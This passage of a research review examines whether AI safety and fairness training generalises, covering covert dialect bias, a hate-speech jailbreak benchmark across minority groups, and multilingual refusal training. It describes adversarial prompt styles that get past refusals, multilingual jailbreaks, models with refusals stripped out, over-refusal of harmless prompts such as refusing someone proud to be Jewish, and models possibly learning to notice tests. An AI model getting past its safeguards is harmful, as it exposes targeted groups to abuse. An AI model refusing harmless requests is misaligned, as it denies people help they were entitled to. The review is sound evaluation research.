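These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. Li and colleagues also found that documents barely improved results on the blackmail-type tests until they added examples of good behaviour, which OpenAI deliberately left out. OpenAI's documents were stories about particular scenarios, while Anthropic's explained a set of values. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI says that different documents, more documents or an earlier start might work better. It also warns that such training could lower measured misbehaviour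 by making models better at noticing tests.

### Overt and covert prejudice

Research on stereotypes has a longer record of training that improves a measure but leaves something else unchanged. This research began with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

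Researchers measured the gender bias of a word by how far its vector $w$ points along a gender direction $g$, roughly the difference between "he" and "she". One popular remedy removed that component from words that ought to be neutral:

$$w' = w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

If $g$ has length one, then $w'\cdot g=0$, and the measured bias is zero for every treated word. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender associations had gone. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original male and female lists with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before treatment. For a second remedy, which changed how the vectors were trained, accuracy fell from 100% to 85.6%. Removing one direction had left most pairs of words about as similar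 as before, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", even though it was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg argue that if someone can recover a bias from the vectors, a program that sorts CVs could easily pick it up too, because such programs learn from the similarities between vectors.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found something similar in language models. Overt prejudice appears when a prompt names a group, and covert prejudice appears when the prompt only hints at the group, in this case through dialect. Without mentioning race in any prompt, the researchers compared how strongly models associated various adjectives with tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and with their equivalents in standard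 American English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt hinted at the group only through dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. The discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes widened, as they report, because the overt ones improved. Their explanation is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally. In this report's terms, covert prejudice was an unmeasured subgroup that showed no clear improvement.

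A gap between dialects could matter in practice. The models tested convicted an imaginary defendant 68.7% of the time when the only evidence was a text in African American English, compared with 62.1% when the text was in standard English.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues looked for hidden associations without using dialect. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words under time pressure. For example, the model gets a list of words about careers and families and has to attach a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is the share of career words given a man's name, plus the share of family words given a woman's name, minus one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an unbiased model scores about 0. Models that showed little bias when asked directly still showed stereotypes on 15 of the 21 topics.

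We can't tell from that result alone what training did, because it includes no measurement from before training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 3 70B that differ only in the training that comes after the initial stage. That training cut agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with good and bad things, the share of responses that paired "black" with the bad things rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral).

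The paper traces this to the ambiguity of the words. The trained model tended to represent "black" and "white" internally as colours, and the paper suggests that its safety behaviour therefore never started. With names typical of Black and white Americans, the trained model's score was only 38.5%. Altering the internal state of a smaller Llama model so that it represented the words as races lowered its score from 97.3% to 71.2%. This looks like the surface-cue route. The model seems to have learned to be careful when it recognised the topic of race, and it didn't recognise that topic in the ambiguous words.

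But if the model takes the words for colours, some of the 91.4% may reflect the ordinary symbolism of black and white rather than a view of people. Prompts that explicitly mentioned colour gave almost the same figure, 93.6%, which is consistent with this reading. The training clearly failed to reduce the association, but it is much less clear whether it made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

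### What newer models show

Written reasoning before the answer can reduce covert bias in some newer models, so training aimed at that bias isn't the only thing that affects it. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' test to models with and without this reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

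It is unclear what the reasoning responds to. It made no difference on neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Apsel and Jones infer that reasoning affects social stereotypes in particular. The models might be applying a principle of fairness when they reason, or they might be recognising a famous kind of test. Some of the largest drops came on notorious stereotypes, such as the one linking men with careers, which fits the second explanation.

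Dialect prejudice persists in recent open models, but it looks small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten of these models 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, and asked them to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or flatmate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after the standard version. This difference was only modestly larger than the variation from trivial changes, such as whether the speaker liked red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which is hard to read as a stereotype.

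The contrast between overt and covert bias may depend on the task. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated tweets in African American English worse, and the difference grew when the prompt included both versions of a tweet. In these comparisons, naming the dialect made two of the models more biased, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' findings suggest. However, labelling a tweet's dialect differs from asking about African Americans, and safety training may cover only the latter.

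Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, as in training, the difference between the two versions' ratings shrank for half the traits, though the paper's lists of which traits improved are inconsistent. When the model rated the tweets side by side, the difference shrank for only four traits and grew for eight. The tweets and traits were of the same kind as in training, so the change of format alone removed much of the gain. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants would need the side-by-side result, because ranking compares applicants with each other.

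In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on seven kinds of task. They claim that safety training suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but leaves them in tasks that don't. Some of their results are evidence against this. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose openly between groups, it refused 22.9% of the time, but every answer it gave was stereotypical. When it completed sentences, a less obvious test, it gave the stereotypical answer only 57% of the time. The results do support the weaker claim that a model's bias score depends heavily on the task. Refusals were also uneven. When models had to fill in a blank about race, they refused 13.6% of prompts with negative descriptions but only 3.4% of those with positive ones, although giving all the praise to one group is also a stereotype.

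### Better decisions with worse explanations

The cases so far involve a different prompt, format or situation, but *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that training can improve one part of an answer while making another part of the same answer worse.

The task was to decide whether a question calls for treating groups differently. A Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic when hiring a director of religious education, but a manager shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The model had to answer yes or no and give an explanation of a few sentences. Llama 3 8B answered yes far too often. It was right in 65.9% of the cases that called for different treatment, but in only 11.3% of those that called for the same treatment.

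Pan and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat, write explanations for the correct decisions, and fine-tuned Llama on them. Accuracy on the equal-treatment cases rose to about 72%, with little change in the others. So a gap of 55 points between two kinds of input nearly closed, because the worse-off kind improved. (Part of the gain came from format, since the original model often gave no usable yes or no, and Pan and colleagues counted those answers as wrong.)

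The explanations, however, had become more harmful in 435 of the 1,624 test cases. In Pan and colleagues' example, the original model's explanation is that the diocese should look only at qualifications, which is wrong but harmless. After training, the explanation correctly states that religion matters, but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. More often, the new explanation no longer pointed out a harmful assumption that the old one had. Accuracy figures don't measure these changes. Only 2% of the explanations from the teacher model, DeepSeek-Chat, had such faults, so the student model mostly didn't copy them from its teacher.

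Asking the teacher for more cautious explanations from the start reduced the harmful cases to 182 but cut accuracy on equal treatment to 59.6%. Pan and colleagues therefore added a repair step, in which DeepSeek-Chat wrote safer explanations for the cases where Llama's had got worse. They then trained Llama further on these explanations, mixed with the original examples. This reduced the number of harmful cases from 435 to 119 without lowering accuracy.

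Pan and colleagues describe finding the 435 cases in the test set, training the model on safer answers to those same prompts, and then counting again on the same set. The fall to 119 may therefore partly reflect memory of the corrected answers, and it does not show whether the repair generalises to other prompts. DeepSeek-Chat was also the teacher and the main judge, and it wrote the corrected answers, so the model may have learned to produce answers to which DeepSeek-Chat gives high scores. Using GPT-4 as the judge instead gave nearly the same final accuracy and toxicity, which reduces this concern.

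Pan and colleagues tested the finished model on new material. On 280 open-ended questions, it scored 90% for handling harmful premises, compared with 69.3% for the original Llama, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. On four outside benchmarks, a toxicity detector scored it significantly better than the original on two and about the same on the others. A hate-speech detector scored it worse on two and better on one. Human reviewers examined the outputs behind the remaining rise in hate scores on one benchmark and judged more than 83% of them harmless, often because they quoted a hateful claim in order to reject it.

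## Training a model to protect more groups of people

Training can also target a gap in how well a model protects different groups of people from harmful requests aimed at them. Brito and colleagues measured this gap in 14 models. They then trained a small model on its own failures, leaving out every example about one group, and checked whether protection for that group improved anyway.

### The benchmark

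The benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 prompts that ask for hateful text about a minority. The English prompts cover 13 groups and the Portuguese prompts cover 9. Some groups appear in both languages, so there are 16 in total, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. To create each prompt, a language model took a hateful statement from an existing dataset, rewrote it as a request, gave it one of 21 kinds of setting, and worded it in one of four adversarial styles meant to get past refusals. The results therefore show how models respond to adversarial prompts, and ordinary requests would produce far fewer unsafe answers.

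Three language models classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained the hateful content, even with a disclaimer, and as safe if it was a refusal, a change of subject or only general safety advice. To check these classifications, three bilingual specialists labelled 2,112 answers by hand. The majority vote matched their labels 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese.

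The first version of the study, *MiJaBench* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), covered only the 12 open models but already included a human check of exactly this size. So the check probably left out the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which have the widest gaps. Judges that are wrong about one time in ten could distort a difference of a few points between groups, but they are unlikely to have created the largest differences.

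### Which groups the models protect

The table gives English defence rates for some of the groups, and higher is better. GPT-4o mini had a defence rate of 54% when the target was Black people and 12% when it was people with mental disabilities. This 42-point gap is the largest within any of the models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Group targeted | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.2 1B |
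|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 37% | 54% | 75% | 43% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 32% | 36% | 63% | 49% |
| Muslims | 30% | 34% | 61% | 43% |
| Native Americans | 23% | 23% | 56% | 32% |
| Chinese people | 19% | 20% | 51% | 27% |
| People with mental disabilities | 17% | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| People with physical disabilities | 17% | 16% | 38% | 32% |
| All 13 groups | 25% | 28% | 58% | 36% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. When Brito and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, a group's distance from its model's average moved by no more than about 2.5 points either way. In Portuguese, the groups ranked in a similar order, but the differences were smaller. Black people were 5 points above the average, disabled people were 4 below, and elderly people, whom the English prompts don't cover, were 7 below.

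Brito and colleagues go too far in saying that defence rates vary this much solely because of the target group, since the prompts also differ in other ways. Each group has its own 2,000 hateful statements, and those about Black people may be more blatant, and so easier to recognise, than those about disabled people. In the paper's example, Llama 3.3 70B refused a prompt about Mexicans and answered one about Chinese people, but the two prompts tell different stories. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided this problem by putting different group names into the same request.

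MiJaBench also covers only minorities and women. Khorramrouz and Levy want safeguards to respond to what a request asks for, whichever group it names. A model that protects all of MiJaBench's groups equally could still fail to meet that standard if it complies more readily with requests that target a dominant group.

### A different ranking in another audit

If models have a fixed ranking of which groups they protect most, other tests should show the same ranking. Al Hasan and Biswas tested models on ToxiGen, which is a good comparison because it supplied MiJaBench's English statements and covers the same 13 groups. They used its prompts without adversarial rewriting, and unsafe answers were rare, below 1% in most models.

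Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, which would support MiJaBench, but their figures for individual models don't show this as a general rule. A disability group is clearly the worst protected only in Airavata. DeepSeek-R1 7B reverses the order, giving unsafe answers to 0.59% of prompts attacking Jews and 0.05% of those attacking people with mental disabilities. Women are the worst protected in Jais, a model from the Middle East, and Latinos in the European model Teuken.

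The audit and MiJaBench both tested Llama 3.1 8B on material from the same dataset, but in different formats. In the audit, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.15% of prompts attacking Black people and to about half that share of prompts attacking disabled people. In MiJaBench, its unsafe-answer rates were 44% for Black people and 68% for people with physical disabilities. It therefore protected Black people worse than disabled people in the audit, but much better in MiJaBench.

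The audit's order is uncertain, though, because its two judges put this model's overall unsafe-answer rate at 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold disagreement larger than most of the gaps between groups. MiJaBench's gaps are far too large for such a disagreement to erase, but they may hold only for adversarial prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas also corrected a distortion that any comparison of refusal rates can suffer from. ToxiGen mixes hateful and harmless prompts, and the mix differs slightly between groups. A group with more hateful prompts will draw more refusals even from a model that treats every group alike. For a group $C$, they therefore calculated the refusal rate it would have with the dataset's overall mix:

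$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal}\mid C)=\sum_{t}P(\text{refusal}\mid C,t)\,P(t)$$

Here $t$ is either harmful or harmless, and $P(t)$ is its share of the whole dataset. The correction was small. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the mix of harmful and harmless inputs had raised the refusal rate for physical disability by 1.16 percentage points.

### Does scale widen the gap?

Brito and colleagues claim that larger models protect groups less equally. Their main example is Qwen 3, a family of open models. The average defence rate in English rose from 2% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 16% in the one with 32 billion, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.004 to 0.062. The larger model's defence rate was 31% for Black people but only 8% for people with physical disabilities.

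A model that defends against 2% of attacks has little room for gaps between groups, so some of this increase is a floor effect. Brito and colleagues recognise that the smallest models look equal mainly because they protect almost no one, but they still conclude that, without targeted training, larger models will protect groups less equally.

If the odds for different groups had kept the same ratios to each other, the standard deviation would have grown roughly in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.134 at 16%. That is a 6.9-fold increase, which would have raised the standard deviation from 0.004 to about 0.027. The rise in $p$ from near zero therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the actual increase in standard deviation.

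The starting value of 0.004 may not reflect a real gap. With 2,000 prompts per group and a true rate of 2% for every group, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.003. The whole 2% could also be judging error, if the judges labeled one harmful answer in fifty as safe. The Qwen comparison is between a model with hardly any protection and a model with some protection, spread unevenly across groups.

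The other two families are more informative. The table uses odds ratios, calculated from the rounded English defence rates, to compare how often models defend Black people and people with physical disabilities. The ratios for the smaller Qwen models are very rough because these models' defence rates are so low.

| Model | Average | Black people | Physical disability | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
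| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 43% | 32% | 11 points | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 49% | 24% | 25 points | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 56% | 32% | 24 points | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 67% | 40% | 27 points | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 11% | 4% | 7 points | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 27% | 6% | 21 points | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 41% | 11% | 30 points | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 42% | 10% | 32 points | 6.5 |
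| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 points | about 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5% | 10% | 3% | 7 points | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 31% | 8% | 23 points | 5.2 |

In every family, the smallest model has the narrowest gap, whether measured as a difference in points or as an odds ratio. The evidence that the gap keeps widening with size among the larger models is weak. From Gemma 3 4B to 27B, the difference grew from 21 points to 32, but the odds ratio barely changed, so a higher average alone would produce most of that growth. Neither measure changed much among the three larger Llama models.

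The jump from Llama 1B to 3B best supports the claim, because the average stayed almost the same while the gap more than doubled. The defence rate for people with mental disabilities fell from 37% to 25%. But the result depends on one unusual model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had a defence rate of 64% in Portuguese, compared with 38% and 34% for the next two sizes. It may have given more off-topic answers in Portuguese, which the judges would have labelled safe.

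Models within a family also differ in more than size. The Llama models come from three releases, and their developers may have changed the safety training between releases. Across families, training seems to matter more than size, since Llama 3.2 1B had a higher average than Gemma 3 27B or Qwen 3 32B. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that safety behaviour differed more between families than within them, although they had too few models to rule out chance.

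### The training experiment

Brito and colleagues then tried to improve protection in the 1B Llama model. They trained it with DPO on prompts it had answered harmfully, using its own answers as the rejected ones and Gemini's refusals as the preferred ones. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Before training, they removed every example about Native Americans. They then tested the model on the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans, and its defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a second run, they kept all the groups but removed whichever of the four adversarial styles had defeated the model most often. The defence rate on that style rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

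The first result shows that training on attacks against other groups can greatly improve protection for one group absent from the training. With 2,000 prompts, chance would move the rate by only about 2 points, so the improvement is real transfer. This counts against the idea that a model has to learn protection separately for every group. Brito and colleagues describe existing safeguards as memorised for particular groups, and take this result to mean that better training could replace those safeguards with a general concept of harm.

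The paper does not show that the gap narrowed, because neither the main text nor the appendices give the other groups' defence rates after training or the standard deviation across groups. The defence rate for Native Americans started 4 points below the model's average and was 73% after training. That would be 22 points below the average if the average rose to 95%, but 2 points below if it rose to 75%.

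The training data may also pass on Gemini's own gap. A prompt could supply a training pair only if Llama failed on it and Gemini refused it, and Gemini refused far more often when the target was Black people. If the two models' failures were independent, about 850 of the 2,000 prompts about Black people would qualify, compared with about 520 of those about people with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the number of pairs across groups.

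The abstract mentions gains for "entirely unseen demographics", but the paper reports only one, Native Americans. The DPO examples left them out, but the model's earlier training surely did not. Eight of the twelve remaining groups were also racial, ethnic, national or religious, so the DPO data still covered many similar groups. Holding out disabled people would have been a harder test.

### What else could produce the same numbers

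Every preferred answer in the training was a refusal, and neither the training nor the test contained a harmless prompt. A model that had learned to refuse all kinds of prompts more often could therefore produce the same gains. The trained model did not refuse everything, because it still gave harmful answers to 27% of the Native American prompts and 61% of those in the unseen style. But it may now refuse many elaborate requests that mention a minority, whether or not they are hateful. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that without harmless prompts they cannot assess over-refusal.

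The worry is realistic. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jews, about twice its average across all groups. Llama 3 8B even refused to answer someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

The score may also have risen without more refusals, because the judges accepted any answer that avoided the hateful content. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that when a 1B Llama model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, its share of harmful answers fell during training while the share of requests it complied with mostly rose. In MiJaBench, a model that DPO had made less coherent could pass by giving off-topic answers, much as some models look safe in languages they can barely write.

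Finally, the model may have learned to recognise the prompts' style. One language model generated all of them, and the Native American prompts used the same settings and adversarial styles as the training examples. The second run is some evidence against this, because the model also improved on a style it had not trained on. Which run shows more transfer depends on the scale, since the rate of safe answers rose more for the unseen group (41 points, versus 33 for the unseen style), but the odds of a safe answer rose more for the unseen style (10-fold, versus 5.7-fold for the group). Even so, the prompts in the unseen style had the same settings and came from the same language model as the rest of the data, so the model could have relied on those similarities.

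### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would train 14 versions of the model, one on all 13 English groups and 13 that each leave out a different group. For each group $g$, the researchers would compare its defence rate $d$ before training, after training without that group, and after training with it. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$T_g=\frac{d_g^{\text{without}}-d_g^{\text{before}}}{d_g^{\text{with}}-d_g^{\text{before}}}$$

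For Native Americans, the rate was 0.32 before training and 0.73 after training without them. If training with them would have raised it to 0.80, then 85% of the gain transferred. If it would have raised it to 0.98, only 62% did. The existing experiment can't distinguish these cases because it included no model trained on every group.

Testing every version of the model on all 13 groups with new prompts would show whether the gaps between groups had narrowed and which groups benefited least. Some extra runs should leave related groups out of training together, such as the two disability groups, or Mexicans and Latinos. Otherwise, any improvement on a group left out of training could come from training on a closely related one.

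The researchers would also need harmless prompts about each group, in the same settings and styles as the hateful ones. If the trained model refused these nearly as often as the hateful ones, it would have learned to refuse prompts because of their style or the group they mention. The researchers could find out which by adding harmless prompts in plain wording. Putting different group names into the same hateful request would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the group targeted and how much from differences between the statements.

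As another control, the researchers could train a version of the model on adversarial prompts about an unrelated topic, such as fraud, with the same styles and number of examples. If protection for Native Americans rose just as much, the training would have taught the model to resist adversarial wording, which is useful but different from learning that hatred of any group is harmful. Repeating the test after further ordinary training, which can weaken safeguards, would show whether the gain lasts.

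None of this requires a large model. Brito and colleagues released their prompts, the models' answers and their scripts, so the main work would be writing good harmless prompts and having people check the judges' labels for each group.

### Training on every group, and on both kinds of answer

If the experiment found poor transfer, adding the missing groups to the training data might not be enough to close the gap. In their Singapore survey study, Tan and colleagues also tested the models on the groups in the training data, and found the same split between accuracy and error as on the unseen groups. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group therefore did not guarantee equal results, at least in predicting opinions.

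Pan and colleagues offer a way to deal with broad refusal. Their training data mixed different-treatment and equal-treatment questions, so a model could not do well by always giving one answer. In three models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the equal-treatment questions rose by 54 to 62 points, while accuracy on the different-treatment questions fell by less than 5. On their 280 open-ended questions, the Llama 3 8B model's refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%, so broad refusal can't explain its improvement. These figures measure gaps between kinds of question, so we can't tell from them whether each group of people benefited equally. The same approach would still suit MiJaBench, where every training pair favours a refusal. Adding harmless prompts about each group, with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal, would reward the model for distinguishing hateful requests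 from harmless ones.

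## Training in some languages and testing in others

Languages allow a cleaner test of transfer than groups of people do. A researcher can put the same request into dozens of languages, so differences in the unsafe-answer rate are harder to attribute to the content of the prompts. The researcher can also easily leave many languages out of the training, whereas Brito and colleagues left out one group.

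### Early studies

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, from Chinese to Javanese. They considered both users who happen to write in another language and attackers who choose the language deliberately and add adversarial wording. Safety training on automatically generated examples cut ChatGPT's unsafe-answer rate by 6.24% in the first situation and by 20.92% in the second, but made the model somewhat less useful.

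Writing training examples for every language is expensive, so developers would like English examples to be enough. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. One of these studies, by Shen and colleagues in 2024, found weak transfer even to Chinese, which has plenty of text.

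Li and colleagues found much better transfer on a different task, in which models continued a piece of text instead of answering a request. They used DPO to train the models on 24,576 English openings, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to prefer the non-toxic one. Then they gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the openings. After training in English alone, that share fell to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

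In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It fell more in languages where the model's internal representations of sentences were more similar to those of their English translations (r = 0.73).

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Li and colleagues used a toxicity detector that covers no low-resource languages, so they could not test the languages where other researchers had found the worst failures. Their task was also different, and a model can learn to avoid insults without learning to recognise and refuse a request for help with a crime.

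### English-only and balanced training

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested directly whether refusals transfer between languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Language models wrote harmful prompts in each language, covering 14 categories such as fraud and violent crime. Each training example contains a prompt, a refusal labelled as the preferred answer, and a compliant answer labelled as the rejected one. The test set has 1,400 other prompts per language.

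A released model already refuses most harmful requests, so it is hard to see what further training adds. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other people had modified to stop refusing. On average, these versions were about equally unsafe in the two groups of languages, but individual languages differed far more. The 8B model's rate of unsafe answers ranged from 26% in German to 79% in Polish, and the 70B model's ranged from 50% to 89% in the same two languages.

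They then trained each model with DPO on four different selections of languages. The table gives average unsafe-answer rates, in per cent.

| Training data | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | – | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| The six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
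| Every language except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's released model, for comparison | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

English-only training made the 70B model much safer in all 12 languages, but it widened the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages from 1.5 to 7.9 points. After training, the low-resource rate was almost eight times the high-resource rate. The gap grew both in points and as a ratio, although a difference in points normally shrinks when rates fall this far. Rates also varied within the low-resource group. The rate was 19.80% in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, but only 2.12% in Polish, lower than the 3.65% in Italian.

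Balanced training nearly closed the 70B model's gap between high- and low-resource languages. The model still gave unsafe answers 4.5 times as often in low-resource languages, but the counts were small, at about 65 unsafe answers versus 14, out of 8,400 prompts in each group. Slovenian was again the worst language, now with 1.47% of answers unsafe.

For the 8B model, the order reverses. Across all 12 languages, balanced training left the highest average rate of the four selections, 3.52%, compared with 2.52% for English-only training. It gave the best result in high-resource languages but the worst in low-resource ones, where English-only training did better. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures contradict this. Their general conclusion that English-only training is not enough fits the 70B model much better than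 the 8B one.

### Two complications in the RefusEU results

The balanced set is 12 times as large as the English-only set, so the 70B model may have improved because it was trained on more examples rather than more languages. Across the four selections of training languages, though, the low-resource rate stayed above 5% when low-resource languages were left out and fell below 3% when they were included. The high-resource set was half the size of the balanced one, but training on it left a low-resource rate nearly seven times as high. This suggests that the choice of languages mattered for the 70B model. A direct test would match the set sizes, either by spreading 2,889 pairs over all 12 languages or by using 34,668 pairs in English.

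The 8B model also tended to stop answering in the user's language. Before the new training, it answered 84.4% of prompts in low-resource languages in the same language. After English-only training, it did so for 47.3% of them, and for 23.4% of Slovak prompts. The 70B model almost always kept to the user's language. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful content, so counting it as safe is reasonable. But it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak, and someone who asked in Slovak may not be able to read the reply.

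Language switching may have made the English-only result look better than it was, but it can't explain the whole reversal. After training on each of the other three selections, the 8B model answered about 70% of low-resource prompts in the right language, yet its unsafe-answer rates still ranged from 2.89% to 5.98%. The two extremes came from nearly identical data, since the balanced set is the set without English plus 2,889 English pairs, which make up 8% of the balanced set. It is hard to see why those pairs would more than double the unsafe-answer rate in Polish and Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues report only one result for each selection, so the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. Repeating each run a few times would show whether the reversal is real.

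Even when trained only on English data, the 8B model did far better in low-resource languages than Meta's released version, at 3.29% compared with 18.49%. But this test favours the new training, because the same process produced the training and test prompts, using the same categories of harm. On RTP-LX, an outside toxicity benchmark, the same model had an unsafe-answer rate of 1.56% in high-resource languages and 0.42% in low-resource ones. It therefore did no worse in low-resource languages there, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that reductions in toxicity transfer easily.

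Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested general knowledge and fluency, but not benign twins. Since every preferred answer was a refusal, some of the low rates could reflect refusal of anything that sounds dangerous. Neuwinger and colleagues later used the MultiJail prompts to test a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU. It gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of the prompts in English and an average of 0.0% in the nine other languages, which include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. This could reflect excellent transfer to distant languages or very broad refusal.

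### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues covered many more languages and included harmless prompts in both the training and the test. They built their dataset, MSafeTemp, by turning a small number of English prompts into templates. A language model replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled blanks, translates the rest of the sentence, and then fills the blanks in the target language. One set of fillings reproduces the original harmful request in translation, another makes the request harmless, and a third comes from a list of groups, institutions and events specific to the place where people speak the language. Other models check the templates and the finished prompts.

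The three versions share a sentence frame, so a model can't easily distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by their general style. This deals with a weakness in the experiment on minority groups, which had no harmless prompts.

The training prompts come from WildGuardMix and are in 44 languages. The main test uses 200 prompts from a different collection, HarmBench, in 60 languages, 16 of which are not in the training data. A model that does well on this test has therefore improved on requests from a different source as well as in new languages.

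Neuwinger and colleagues first applied SFT with a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions. They then ran DPO on answers that each model had written itself. Most of the DPO pairs train the models to be helpful. In 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, an open Swiss model, the preferred answer is helpful and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal, because after SFT the model rarely gave harmful answers that could serve as rejected ones.

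The table gives the results on the HarmBench prompts, in per cent. The over-refusal figures are averages across languages.

| Model | Stage | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, all languages | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Released model | 1.3 | 21.5 | 2.7 |
| | After SFT | 1.5 | 4.3 | 28.4 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Released model | 9.9 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
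| | After SFT | 0.7 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 8B | Released model | 5.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| | After SFT | 2.4 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

Olmo started with by far the widest gap. The released model looks safe when tested only in English, where SFT changed almost nothing. The two stages together cut its average unsafe-answer rate across all the languages from 21.5% to 2.9%. The difference between that average and the English rate fell from 20.2 points to 2.6, and the ratio between them fell from about 17 to 10.

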